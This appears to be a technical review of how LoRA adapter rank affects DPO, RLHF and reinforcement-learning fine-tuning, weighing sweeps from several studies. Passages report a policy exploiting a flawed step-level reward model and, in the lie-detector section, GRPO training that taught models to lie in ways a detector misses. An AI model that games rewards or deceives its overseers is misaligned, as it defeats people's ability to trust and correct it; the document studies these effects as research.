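Sidahmed and colleagues write in the text that the policies perform better as the rank increases, but in the caption to the results table they write that they saw no significant variation with rank.

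The UI automation results support the text, as the score rises with each increase in rank, by 8.7 points in total. The helpfulness results also support it, but less clearly, because rank 8 does worse than rank 4. The harmlessness results support the caption, since the highest score is at rank 1 and the differences are small. The results for the two kinds of summary also support the caption, as the scores vary by only about 2.4 points. The test set for message summaries has 500 conversations, so each win rate for that task has a sampling error of about 2 points.

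Taken together, the scores across the columns support the claim in the text. Rank 16 has the highest score of the four ranks on every task except harmlessness. If rank made no difference and the tasks were independent, rank 16 would come first on at least four of the five tasks only about 1.6 per cent of the time. The tasks are not quite independent, because the two kinds of summary share a reward model. Still, the policies most likely improve slightly between rank 4 and rank 16, by an amount too small to detect on a single task.

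The results for Gemini Pro were similar. Reinforcement learning with LoRA raised its accuracy on questions about images by 3.0 points at ranks 1 and 4, 2.5 at rank 8, 3.1 at rank 16 and 3.9 at rank 32. Full fine-tuning raised it more, by 5.5 points.

The paper's main comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning does not show this variation. It uses LoRA policies trained at rank 1 for harmlessness, rank 32 for image questions and rank 16 for everything else. A developer who had to pick one rank in advance would get slightly worse results than those reported.

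### Why harmlessness and UI automation differ

The harmless rate is the most relevant result for safety training and the strongest evidence for rank 1. With only one update direction per attention matrix, training cut the share of harmful responses from 24.5 to 1.8 per cent.

The task may have been easy, however. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024), a study from Mila and IBM Research, points out that in many of the "harmless" responses in the Anthropic dataset, the model declines to answer. Declining provocative requests is a simple change of behaviour that a rank-1 adapter could plausibly learn. A sweep that also counted refusals of ordinary requests as failures might find that higher ranks do better.

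The harmless rate also can't show which rank is safest. In a check on 50 examples, the judge disagreed with human labels about 9 per cent of the time, and the apparent advantage of rank 1 over rank 16 is much smaller than that disagreement rate.

UI automation is the main evidence against rank 1. The right action on a phone screen depends on the task, the app and what is on the screen, so one direction per matrix may plausibly be too few. But other results on the same task suggest that something besides capacity limited these runs. Rank 16 beat full fine-tuning by 4.8 points with PaLM 2 S and by 17 points with XS (69.4 to 52.4 per cent). Full fine-tuning can represent any change that LoRA can, so the fully fine-tuned policies must have trained badly. The rank-1 policy may have trained badly too, in which case a different learning rate could have improved its results.

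The researchers list one policy learning rate for each kind of summary: 0.00001 for Reddit posts, chosen after trying five values, and 0.0001 for messages. They appear to have used the same rate at every rank, so the small advantage of rank 16 on summaries could come from step size as easily as from capacity.

The results on PaLM 2 S may not hold for smaller models. With XXS, the smallest model, a rank-16 policy won 31.7 per cent of comparisons on Reddit summaries, against 48.4 per cent for full fine-tuning. Sidahmed and colleagues write that LoRA fell "marginally short" on this model, which is fair for harmlessness, where both methods scored 96.6 per cent, but understates the gap of nearly 17 points on summaries. They swept the policy's rank only on PaLM 2 S and Gemini Pro, so their results don't show whether a higher rank would have closed that gap.

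The researchers conclude that larger models are easier to adapt with a small rank. If so, the case for small ranks should be stronger for today's models than it was for PaLM 2, though this extrapolates from three sizes of one model family. Lowering the rank from 16 to 1 had little practical benefit anyway, because the adapters were so small compared with the model that rank barely affected training memory or speed.

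### DPO with 4,000 trained numbers

*LoRTA* (Hounie, Kanatsoulis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether DPO can work with fewer parameters than rank-1 LoRA. On Llama 2 7B, a rank-1 LoRA adapter for the query and value matrices trains about 524,000 parameters, because every adapted matrix in every layer has its own A and B. LoRTA instead uses one set of directions for the whole model and learns separate multipliers for each layer, matrix type and attention head. At rank 1, this takes about 4,000 parameters.

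The researchers trained both adapters for one epoch on a public set of preference pairs, with β = 0.1. The DPO loss on held-out pairs started at about 0.69 and ended at 0.44 for LoRA and 0.43 for LoRTA. Their MT-Bench scores were 4.08 and 4.14, but MT-Bench is too insensitive for a difference of 0.06 to mean much. Judging by the held-out loss, an adapter with less than a hundredth of the parameters of rank-1 LoRA learned the preferences in this dataset just as well.

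LoRTA's held-out loss went up and down as its rank increased. Most ranks beat LoRA, but rank 2 was worse. The same researchers also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on example responses, and the loss fell steadily as the adapter grew. This contrast fits the idea that DPO benefits less from extra capacity than SFT does.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this curve. The ranks are for LoRTA, and a rank-8 LoRTA adapter is far more constrained than a rank-8 LoRA adapter. The researchers also did not tune the settings for DPO. They used a learning rate of 0.00005 and α = 16 and suggested that more tuning might be needed to stabilize the results across ranks, so the erratic curve does not show that higher ranks have no benefit.

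Hounie and colleagues also tried to compress LoRA adapters after training. They took rank-8 adapters from the DPO experiment and approximated each weight change as closely as they could using directions shared across attention heads. The approximations were poor, with an average relative error of 0.83 (an approximation of all zeros would have an error of 1). So LoRA training had not produced a compact solution, even though adapters that were compact from the start did about as well. Inspecting a trained adapter can therefore overstate the rank the task needs, because the adapter may use all its available directions even when the task needs fewer.

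### Rank 16 as the winner of a grid search

The Mila and IBM study mentioned above included over 300 experiments with DPO and SFT on 7-billion-parameter models, measuring both helpfulness and harmlessness. Its abstract lists adapter rank among the factors that preference training is sensitive to, but all the DPO runs used rank 16, so they are not evidence that one rank works better than another for DPO.

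But rank is not one of the factors they compare. In an appendix, they report choosing the DPO settings by a grid search over ranks 8, 16 and 32 and α values of 16, 32 and 64, based on validation performance. The best combination was rank 16 with α = 32. They don't report scores for the other eight, so rank 16 could have won by a wide margin or by chance. The grid also includes no rank below 8. The result is compatible both with saturation at rank 4 and with a real benefit from rank 16.

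The grid search for SFT covered ranks 32, 64 and 128 and selected rank 64 with α = 16. This rank is not directly comparable with the DPO rank of 16, because the SFT adapters covered only the query and value matrices, while the DPO adapters covered all the attention and MLP matrices. On LLaMA-1 7B, one of the models in the study, the rank-16 DPO adapter is larger than the rank-64 SFT adapter, with 40 million parameters compared with 33.6 million. The scaling factor γ also differs, at 0.25 for SFT and 2 for DPO.

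### Ranks 4, 16 and 64 on Llama 3

*Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (Oi, Ukai and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent sweep that tests ordinary LoRA directly. The team trained Llama 3 8B on preference data built from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and compared DPO with their own variant, ADPO. The table gives accuracy on the test problems in per cent.

| Method | r = 4 | r = 16 | r = 64 | Full fine-tuning |
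|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.53 | 64.37 | 63.84 | 64.37 |
| ADPO | 65.81 | 68.08 | 68.23 | 67.32 |

With DPO, a sixteenfold increase in rank barely changed GSM8K accuracy. The best and worst of the three ranks differed by 0.84 points, or 11 of the 1,319 test problems. Raising β from 0.5 to 1 had a larger effect, increasing accuracy at rank 16 by 1.9 points, from 62.47 to 64.37 per cent.

The full fine-tuning result for DPO is questionable as further support because it matches the rank-16 result to two decimal places. The two accuracies on a second benchmark of harder mathematics problems are also identical, at 18.00 per cent. This could be a coincidence, or the researchers may have copied the LoRA baseline into the table for full fine-tuning.

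ADPO seems to level off at about rank 16, on the same model and task where DPO is already level at rank 4. ADPO's accuracy rises by 2.3 points between ranks 4 and 16, but by only 0.15 points between ranks 16 and 64. The first rise is unlikely to be due to the randomness of training, because the standard deviation over three training runs at rank 16 was only 0.19 points. ADPO's lead over DPO grows from 2.3 points at rank 4 to 3.7 at rank 16 and 4.4 at rank 64.

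The two methods differ only in their loss. DPO applies the logistic function once, to a comparison of the whole preferred and rejected responses. ADPO divides each response into segments (256 in the main experiments), applies the logistic function to the comparison for each segment, and adds up the losses. In DPO, a large difference on a few words can make the loss for the whole pair small, after which that pair hardly affects training. In ADPO, the other segments continue to affect training until they also show a large difference.

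This may explain the difference in rank, though Oi and colleagues do not test it. A loss that can be satisfied by changing a few words may need fewer independent directions than one that requires changes throughout the response. If so, the low saturation ranks are partly due to the DPO loss and may not carry over to other ways of learning from the same preferences.

The learning rate is again a possible alternative explanation. The researchers used 0.00002 for both methods and do not describe retuning it for each rank. If that rate was too low for ADPO at rank 4, tuning could shrink or eliminate the apparent benefit of a higher rank.

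This sweep is newer than Google's but does not replace it, because it measured whether mathematics answers were correct. A win rate measures whether a judge prefers the response, and it could level off at a different rank. Oi and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on general conversation, where DPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 40.3 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, but they did not vary the rank in that experiment. For judged win rates, the case for single-digit ranks therefore still relies on Google's 2024 results with PaLM 2, a model family from 2023.

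## The argument that reinforcement learning needs almost no adapter capacity

In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab argued that low ranks should be enough for reinforcement learning in general, because each response gives the model so little information about what earns reward that even a rank-1 adapter can store all of it. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, usually to a mathematics problem. The argument extends fairly well to RLHF, but not to DPO on a fixed dataset.

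### Counting the bits

In a policy-gradient algorithm, the model writes a response, receives a score, and becomes more or less likely to write that response again. One such attempt is an episode. The update from an episode is

G = Adv · ∇log π(y|x)

where the gradient is the direction that makes response y more likely. The advantage, Adv, is the amount by which the score beat expectations. Thinking Machines Lab sampled several responses to each problem and subtracted their average score.

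Only the advantage contains new information about which answers are correct. The model wrote y itself, so the gradient of log π(y|x) adds none, given the training history. Processing a signal cannot add information to it, so the information G carries about the reward function cannot exceed the entropy of the advantage. For a right-or-wrong reward, that is at most one bit per episode, and often less, whatever the size of the model. A response yields about 0.47 bits if the model already solves the problem 90 per cent of the time, and none if it always fails.

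One of the company's experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each, which gives at most 320,000 bits of information, or one bit per response. A rank-1 adapter on every weight matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters. Earlier research on synthetic data found that networks can store about two bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold nearly twenty times as much information as the training supplies. Supervised training provides roughly one bit per token, so a response of a thousand tokens provides about a thousand bits, compared with at most one in reinforcement learning.

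This argument bounds how much the model learns, but does not directly bound the rank of the weight change. A matrix can take very few bits to describe and still have full rank, as the identity matrix does. The bit count therefore does not determine whether any rank-1 change produces a good policy, or whether training can find it.

### Rank 1 on mathematics problems

Thinking Machines Lab ran its first experiments on GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset. The researchers chose the Llama 3.1 8B base model because Qwen models were pretrained on data that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. They tried a range of learning rates for each LoRA rank and for full fine-tuning. At its best learning rate, rank-1 LoRA matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning, within the considerable noise of reinforcement learning. LoRA also performed well over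 a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning did.

They then trained Qwen3 8B on DeepMath, a larger and generally harder set. With the best learning rate for each setting, the learning curves for different LoRA ranks and full fine-tuning were almost identical. Results on the AIME, a mathematics competition, were also similar. With both LoRA and full fine-tuning, the model learned to write longer solutions in which it backtracked and checked its work.

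Hugging Face reproduced part of this result with SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. Over 500 steps, the average training reward at rank 1 followed that of full fine-tuning. The learning rate was 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.000001 for full fine-tuning. The company tested no other rank, and training reward is weaker evidence than accuracy on new problems.

In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems. They used standard scaling with α = 32 and a learning rate of 0.00001 at every rank. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

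| r = 1 | r = 4 | r = 8 | r = 16 | r = 32 | r = 64 | r = 128 | r = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

Ranks 1 and 4 tied for the best result. The differences up to rank 64 are probably too small to interpret, since full fine-tuning in the same study had a standard deviation of 7.6 points across three seeds. The collapse at high rank is real, however, and rank 256 failed again with a second seed. Since a higher rank only adds capacity, the collapse must come from how the model was trained. Thinking Machines Lab saw no collapse on the same base model with tuned learning rates, and Kazakov and Javat acknowledge that tuning each rank separately could change the rank at which the collapse begins.

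### A study that advises against rank 1

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, reached the opposite conclusion about rank 1. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,400 mathematics problems and tested it on six benchmarks. The first row of the table gives the averages they reported, in per cent. These averages do not match the six benchmark scores they list, so the second row gives the plain mean of those scores.

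| Average | Untrained | r = 1 | r = 8 | r = 16 | r = 32 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 40.5 | 40.5 | 42.3 | 43.9 | 42.5 | 44.9 |
| Mean of listed scores | 36.6 | 34.5 | 36.3 | 37.8 | 36.6 | 38.8 |

Rank 1 comes last among the trained models in both rows and does no better than the untrained model. Yin and colleagues conclude that very small adapters restrict reasoning, and they recommend a moderate rank such as 16 or 32.

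The scores are poor evidence of a capacity limit. A rank-1 adapter can leave the model unchanged, so its score below the starting model in the second row must be due to training or chance. Rank 32 also scores a reported 1.4 points below rank 16, and full fine-tuning gains only 4.4 points. The model had already learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, which may have left little for reinforcement learning to add.

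Yin and colleagues also did not report retuning the learning rate for each rank. They used 0.00001 in the main experiments and tried only lower rates as alternatives. How much this matters depends on α, which was 64 at rank 32. If they kept α at 64, the best learning rate should have been similar at every rank. If they set α to twice the rank, Chen and colleagues' scaling rule implies that the best rate for rank 1 is √32 (about 5.7) times the best rate for rank 32. In that case, rank 1 may have trained too slowly.

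Their practical advice does not depend on rank 1 being too small, because a moderate rank costs so little extra.

### Thirteen parameters

If the bit-counting argument is right, reinforcement learning might work with far fewer parameters than rank-1 LoRA. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested this with a method called TinyLoRA. They start from the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix, which breaks it into directions ordered by how strongly the matrix uses them. TinyLoRA keeps the top directions fixed and changes the weights by

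UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the decomposition, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Only the numbers v₁ to v_u are trained, and many weight matrices can share them. The main experiments keep two directions per matrix, so the change to each matrix can have rank 2. The TinyLoRA experiments therefore test how many trained numbers the task needs, not whether a rank below 1 is enough.

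The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K with both reinforcement learning and SFT. They tried seven learning rates for each adapter size and averaged the results over three seeds. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Untrained | 13 parameters | 120 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 76 | 91 | 95 |
| SFT | 76 | 83 | 84 |

The comparison with SFT is the best support for the bit-counting argument, because only the training signal differs between the two, not the model or the number of parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT makes the model store irrelevant details of the example solutions along with the useful parts. In reinforcement learning, features that lead to correct answers correlate with the reward, while the effects of other features tend to cancel out over many samples.

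The experiment also shows how loose the bound can be. Three passes through 7,500 problems, with four responses to each, make 90,000 episodes and so provide up to 90,000 bits, while thirteen 16-bit parameters hold only 208. The model evidently needed very little of this information to improve, probably because it could already do most of the mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed the style of its answers, for example by making them longer.

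In a second set of experiments, with different training and evaluation settings, the model already scored 88.2 per cent on GSM8K before this training, and training 13 parameters raised the score only to 91.8 per cent. Much of the 15-point gain in the first experiment may therefore have come from learning how to present answers.

Tiny adapters did less well when there was more to learn. Qwen2.5-Math 7B averaged 37.2 per cent on six benchmarks before training and 59.5 per cent after full fine-tuning. An adapter with 196 parameters got 29 per cent of that gain, and one with about 100,000 got 80 per cent. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance. Rank-1 LoRA trains far more than 100,000 parameters, so these results don't contradict the claim about rank 1. But they show that the capacity needed depends on the model and the task as well as on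 the number of episodes.

### Denser rewards

If information determines the rank a task needs, a reward that gives more information per response should need a higher rank. Mark Gernitis tested this prediction in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a student project for a 2026 Stanford course. He trained Qwen3 1.7B on MATH with three kinds of reward: one for a correct final answer, one for each reasoning step, and one for each token, based on how likely a larger model was to write it. He compared ranks from 1 to 256 with full fine-tuning, using three seeds for each.

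With the final-answer reward, accuracy rose from 37.5 per cent to 55.0 at rank 1, 54.7 at rank 256 and 55.3 with full fine-tuning. With the per-token reward, the results were 42.7, 43.0 and 42.0. Rank 4 reached only 46.7 per cent with the final-answer reward, but this is probably noise, since rank 1 did much better and the test set had only 100 problems.

Gernitis concludes that the capacity hypothesis is false, but his runs were probably too short to fill a rank-1 adapter. Each run had 100 steps with 16 responses of at most 1,536 tokens, or under 2.5 million tokens in total. At one bit per token, that is about as much information as a rank-1 adapter for this model could store in its roughly one million parameters. The hypothesis therefore predicts the same per-token result. A proper test would need many times more training.

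### Preference pairs

A preference label also carries at most one bit. It is tempting to conclude that DPO on 42,000 pairs, the size of Google's harmlessness dataset, teaches the model at most 42,000 bits. This would be a mistake. The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

−βσ(−m) · ( ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) )

where m is the quantity inside the logistic function in the loss. The label decides only which response is y⁺. The direction of the update depends on every token of both responses.

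A policy gradient also passes through every token, but the policy generated those tokens itself, so they contain no new information for it. In a fixed preference dataset, people or other models usually wrote the responses, so the policy can learn from the text itself. If every preferred response came from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model, the labels would add no information for anyone who knew the sources. DPO would still push the policy towards the strong model's way of writing.

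If the responses averaged 100 tokens, the 42,000 pairs would contain 8.4 million tokens, or about 8.4 million bits at one bit per token. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B can hold about 6 million bits, so it might be too small by the token count even though it has ample room by the label count. Counting bits therefore cannot settle the question for DPO. The requirement is probably well below the token count, because DPO only has to separate the two responses, not reproduce them. The earlier DPO experiment, in which about 4,000 parameters did as well as rank-1 LoRA, also suggests a lower requirement.

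The argument does apply to online versions of DPO, in which the current policy writes both responses and a judge labels them. Once the responses are written, only the label adds information, so each pair again supplies at most one bit about the judge's preferences.

### When the reward is a learned preference model

Most of the argument also applies to RLHF, because the policy still writes its own responses. The reward is a continuous score instead of a right-or-wrong grade, which slightly raises the limit on information per episode. If the training could distinguish 256 levels of reward, each episode would supply at most 8 bits, and 320,000 episodes would supply at most about 2.6 million. That still fits in a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B. The KL penalty adds no information about people's preferences, because it only compares the policy with its own starting point. The small differences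 between ranks in Google's RLHF policies are consistent with this argument.

For the reward model, however, the bit count sets no useful limit on the required rank, because the model trains on preference pairs whose text it did not generate.

A learned reward also changes what the policy learns. A program that checks answers rewards only correct ones (apart from errors in the checker), but a reward model can give high scores to bad responses. The few bits that reach the policy may then train it to exploit those mistakes. This happened in Gernitis's runs with a reward for each reasoning step, where a learned model scored whether each step looked sound without seeing the correct answer. Accuracy rose to between 46 and 51 per cent, then fell to zero at every rank and with full fine-tuning, as the policy wrote more and more steps and never gave an answer. This was partly because of how his algorithm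 added up the step rewards, which also made the updates far too large. A preference model that scores whole responses would not have that flaw, but the collapse shows that a rank-1 adapter has enough capacity to exploit a bad reward.

Low rank might still help by keeping the policy close to the reference model, where a reward model's scores are more reliable. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) measured this distance at ranks from 4 to 128 in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, a workshop paper from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories. They trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K for 300 steps. The KL divergence from the starting model grew with rank in all three, and was about ten times as large at ranks 64 and above as at ranks 16 and below. GSM8K accuracy hardly changed with rank for Llama and Qwen. For Gemma,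 it rose steadily with rank from 48.2 to 52.3 per cent without a KL penalty, but not with one.

Rottman and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the divergence, and this bound increases with rank. The proof covers a single layer trained by plain gradient descent and assumes that both adapter matrices start random, whereas LoRA normally starts with B at zero. The researchers present the bound as intuition, not as a prediction for real language models.

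Differences in step size could explain the measured divergence just as well as differences in rank. All ranks shared a learning rate of 0.000005, and the paper does not specify α. If α rose in proportion to rank, the first step at rank 128 was 32 times as large as at rank 4, which alone would have moved the policy further. The same problem affects the paper's comparison with full fine-tuning. Without a KL penalty, full fine-tuning's reward fell to zero, while a rank-16 adapter maintained its reward. Both used the same learning rate, although Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate for full fine-tuning is about a tenth of the best rate for LoRA.

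For RLHF, the useful experiment would compare ranks at the same KL divergence and have an independent judge rate the responses. If low-rank policies won more often, low rank would offer some protection against a flawed reward model. If they did equally well, a developer could get the same effect at any rank with a lower learning rate, a stronger KL penalty or a shorter run.

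## The case for ranks in the hundreds

Advocates of high ranks argue that results in rank sweeps level off at rank 4 or 8 because LoRA's scaling factor is flawed, and that the tasks themselves would benefit from larger adapters. On this view, standard scaling makes a large adapter learn too slowly to use its extra directions. Hugging Face's *Rank-Stabilized LoRA* attributes the plateau mainly to this slow learning and disputes that it shows fine-tuning is a low-dimensional problem. The proposed remedy is to switch to rank-stabilized scaling and raise the rank as far as memory allows, which takes extra resources only during training.

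Kalajdzievski points out that the theorem behind rank-stabilized scaling covers only whether learning stays stable as rank grows, not how good the learned features are, so it does not imply that higher ranks give better models. He expected large adapters to do better because earlier researchers had found that full fine-tuning consistently beat methods that train fewer parameters. The case for high ranks therefore depends on experiments, and the main one for preference training is Hugging Face's DPO demonstration.

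### The OpenChat experiment

The demonstration trained OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. Each run lasted one epoch with β = 0.1 and adapters on the attention and MLP matrices. The three trained models all used α = 16 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The table gives their MT-Bench scores out of 10.

| Model | γ | γr | First answers | Follow-ups | Average |
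|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 before DPO | – | – | 8.21 | 7.38 | 7.79 |
| Rank 16, standard scaling | 1 | 16 | 8.34 | 7.53 | 7.93 |
| Rank 256, standard scaling | 0.0625 | 16 | 8.30 | 7.63 | 7.96 |
| Rank 256, rank-stabilized scaling | 1 | 256 | 8.43 | 7.75 | 8.09 |

At rank 256, the rank-stabilized adapter scored 0.30 points higher than the original model, about twice the gain at rank 16. It scored highest on both first answers and follow-ups. Under standard scaling, rank 256 did little better than rank 16. Training took only about 10 per cent longer at rank 256 (2 hours 19 minutes) than at rank 16 (2 hours 7 minutes).

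Rank-stabilized scaling beat standard scaling at rank 256 by 0.125 points on MT-Bench, a small lead for a benchmark of 160 answers. It amounts to 20 marks out of a possible 1,600, and each score comes from a single training run. If the difference between GPT-4's marks for two models' answers to the same question had a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.16, which is larger than the lead. But MT-Bench is insensitive to how much a model has learned, so a real improvement could also produce a lead this small.

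### Rank or step size

Even if the lead is real, the experiment cannot show that rank caused it. Its optimizer, Adafactor, behaves much like Adam here, so the size of the first training step is proportional to γr. The winning adapter's first step was therefore 16 times as large as those of the other two. Arranging the average scores by rank and step size shows which comparison is missing.

| Rank | γr = 16 | γr = 256 |
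|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.93 | not tested |
| 256 | 7.96 | 8.09 |

Raising the rank at a fixed step size added 0.03 points, while raising the step size at a fixed rank added 0.125. The comparison lacks a rank-16 adapter with steps 16 times as large, which Hugging Face could have produced by setting α to 256 or the learning rate to 0.000008. A score of about 8.09 for that adapter would mean that step size explains the whole lead, while a score of about 7.93 would mean that the improvement requires both a high rank and larger steps.

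The difference in step size probably lasted for most of the run. In many LoRA runs, A soon moves away from its random initial values, which makes step size depend less on rank. Here the learning rate was so low that this would have taken about 31,000 steps, if A's entries started with a standard deviation of 1/√4096. At 96 pairs per step, that is about 3 million pairs, and UltraFeedback has only about 60,000.

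Larger steps help only if the original steps were too small, and the source of the learning rate suggests that they were. Hugging Face took every setting except the LoRA parameters and the chat template from a recipe for full fine-tuning of Zephyr, another 7-billion-parameter model. LoRA usually needs a learning rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning does, and the *lora primer* in Thinking Machines' documentation warns that people often keep their old rate by mistake when they switch.

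Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, an adapter trained with DPO on the same preference data, used a learning rate of 0.000005, ten times the rate in the OpenChat experiment. Its loss on held-out pairs ended at 0.55, compared with 0.69 for an untrained adapter, so it still learned at the higher rate. The comparison with the OpenChat experiment is rough because the best learning rate also depends on the adapter's rank and α.

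Both adapters with standard scaling were most likely undertrained because the learning rate was too low, and rank-stabilized scaling made up for it. This is an inference from the settings, and the missing run could prove it wrong. In Kalajdzievski's supervised experiment, tuning the learning rate at rank 4 closed all but a small part of the gap to rank 2048. A small gap might also remain for DPO.

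In a supervised test in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a higher learning rate largely compensated for a small scaling factor at high rank. With standard scaling and α = 256, the best GSM8K accuracy was 76.57 per cent, at a learning rate of 0.0001. With α = 16, accuracy reached 76.12 per cent at a rate of 0.0005, a difference of about six of the 1,319 test problems. Both results were slightly better than the 75.50 per cent achieved at rank 8, so standard scaling did not stop the large adapter from learning when the learning rate was high enough.

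### Later DPO comparisons

A larger comparison of ranks under DPO found no clear benefit from going above 16. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters at ranks 16 and 64. The models acted as agents in ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the tasks are legitimate but risky requests, such as one to raise a patient's medication dose that doesn't give the new amount. A safe agent would check the records first instead of guessing.

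Plaut trained each model for safety, for helpfulness, for both at once, and for one and then the other in each order. With two values of β, three random seeds and two LLM judges to label the training data, this makes 240 combinations at each rank. To discourage models from learning one judge's quirks, Plaut had the other judge score the results. He describes the results at the two ranks as "roughly the same". With so many combinations, a large and consistent advantage for rank 64 would have been hard to miss.

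In the same experiment, 84 per cent of the safety gains at rank 16 survived later training on helpfulness. Results at rank 64 were similar, so they do not support the idea that the gains survived because the second round of training lacked the capacity to overwrite the first.

Plaut did not vary the learning rate or test ranks in the hundreds, so his runs do not provide the comparison missing from the OpenChat experiment. He wanted to include full fine-tuning but did not have enough memory. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024) offers some DPO evidence in the other direction, since both task performance and the rate of rejecting out-of-scope requests appeared to rise with rank on one task.

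### Rank 512 in a study of lie detectors

Some safety researchers choose very high ranks as a precaution. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied whether using a lie detector to help label preference data makes a model honest or teaches it to lie in ways the detector misses. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and about 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful and a deceptive response.

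Cundy and Gleave used rank 256 for the reward model and rank 512 for SFT, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. They explain that smaller ranks such as 16 had given "inconsistent results" in SFT, so they chose a high rank to avoid problems, although it needed more memory.

This observation is weak evidence about preference training because it concerns the SFT stage, and Cundy and Gleave do not report the scores, the number of runs or what was inconsistent. They used rank 512 for DPO and GRPO but do not report comparing ranks for either.

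The learning rate could also explain the trouble at rank 16. Cundy and Gleave always set α to twice the rank, so γ was 2 and γr rose from 32 at rank 16 to 1,024 at rank 512. They trained the SFT model with a learning rate of 0.00001. If they used the same learning rate in the rank-16 trials, it probably suited the small adapters less well than the large ones.

*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), which compares two optimizers, gives an idea of the size of this mismatch. It also sets α to twice the rank, and it includes a search for the best learning rate at each rank in supervised training. With Adam, the best rates were:

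| Dataset | r = 2 | r = 16 | r = 64 | r = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.00007 |
| Code-Feedback (programming) | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |

The best learning rate at rank 16 was five to seven times the best rate at rank 512. This fits the inverse-square-root rule for a constant γ, which predicts a ratio of √32, or about 5.7. A rate that worked well at rank 512 would therefore have been several times too low at rank 16.

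A low learning rate could make small adapters inconsistent as well as slow. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the adapter's A matrix would take about 1,600 steps to move away from its random initial values, but one epoch of this SFT data takes fewer than 500. A rank-16 adapter would therefore depend heavily on its 16 random initial input directions, and its performance could vary between seeds. A rank-512 adapter has 32 times as many directions, so the differences between seeds would largely average out. Cundy and Gleave did not test this explanation, but if it is right, a higher learning rate might have made rank 16 reliable too.

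Their main result does not depend on whether rank 512 was necessary. When the detector caught fewer than about 70 per cent of lies, GRPO produced policies that lied in over 85 per cent of their responses. DPO kept the rate below 25 per cent for realistic detectors. Both methods used rank 512, so adapter size cannot explain why DPO policies lied less. It is unknown whether a small adapter would have learned to evade the detector under GRPO, but the bit-counting argument gives no reason to expect that it would fail.

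### When supervised training needs a higher rank

Supervised training gives the clearest evidence that low ranks can run out of capacity. Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama and Qwen models at ranks from 1 to 512 for one epoch on Tulu 3, a set of instructions with example responses, and on part of OpenThoughts 3, which contains worked reasoning. For each rank and training step, the researchers plotted the lowest loss across all the learning rates they tried, so the differences between ranks are unlikely to come from a badly chosen learning rate.

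At first, all the ranks followed the same curve as full fine-tuning, with the loss falling in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Low ranks then fell behind, and the higher the rank, the later this happened. High-rank adapters stayed close to full fine-tuning to the end. The low-rank adapters kept improving after they fell behind, but needed more steps for the same reduction in loss.

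So the saturation rank depends on how much there is to learn. With a short run or a small dataset, training can end before even rank 4 falls behind. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, found the same pattern when it trained models to write clinical notes. Ranks 1 and 4 matched full fine-tuning on smaller datasets but fell behind at 30,000 examples, while ranks 8 and above kept up.

Baseten's result also allows a rough check of the capacity estimate. The examples had about 1,000 output tokens each, so 30,000 of them contain about 30 million bits at one bit per token. If the model was about the size of Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-4 adapter on every weight matrix could hold about 24 million bits and a rank-8 adapter about 48 million. Rank 4 should therefore run out of capacity at roughly this dataset size, while rank 8 should still have enough.

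The same calculation suggests that typical preference datasets do not need ranks in the hundreds. In the OpenChat experiment, each prompt and response together had at most 1,024 tokens, so 60,000 pairs contain at most about 123 million tokens. An adapter of about rank 20 on a model of this size could hold one bit per token, and DPO probably needs less. Rank 256 would have more than ten times the required capacity.

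The estimate could be wrong by a large factor, because the figure of two bits per parameter comes from very long training on synthetic data, and an adapter may start to learn more slowly well before it is full. Thinking Machines Lab describes the capacity needed for supervised learning as an open question. But the supervised curves give no direct reason to expect a benefit from rank 256 on a preference dataset of this size. They are more relevant to a developer who runs SFT on a large dataset before DPO, since the SFT stage might need a high rank even if the DPO stage does not.

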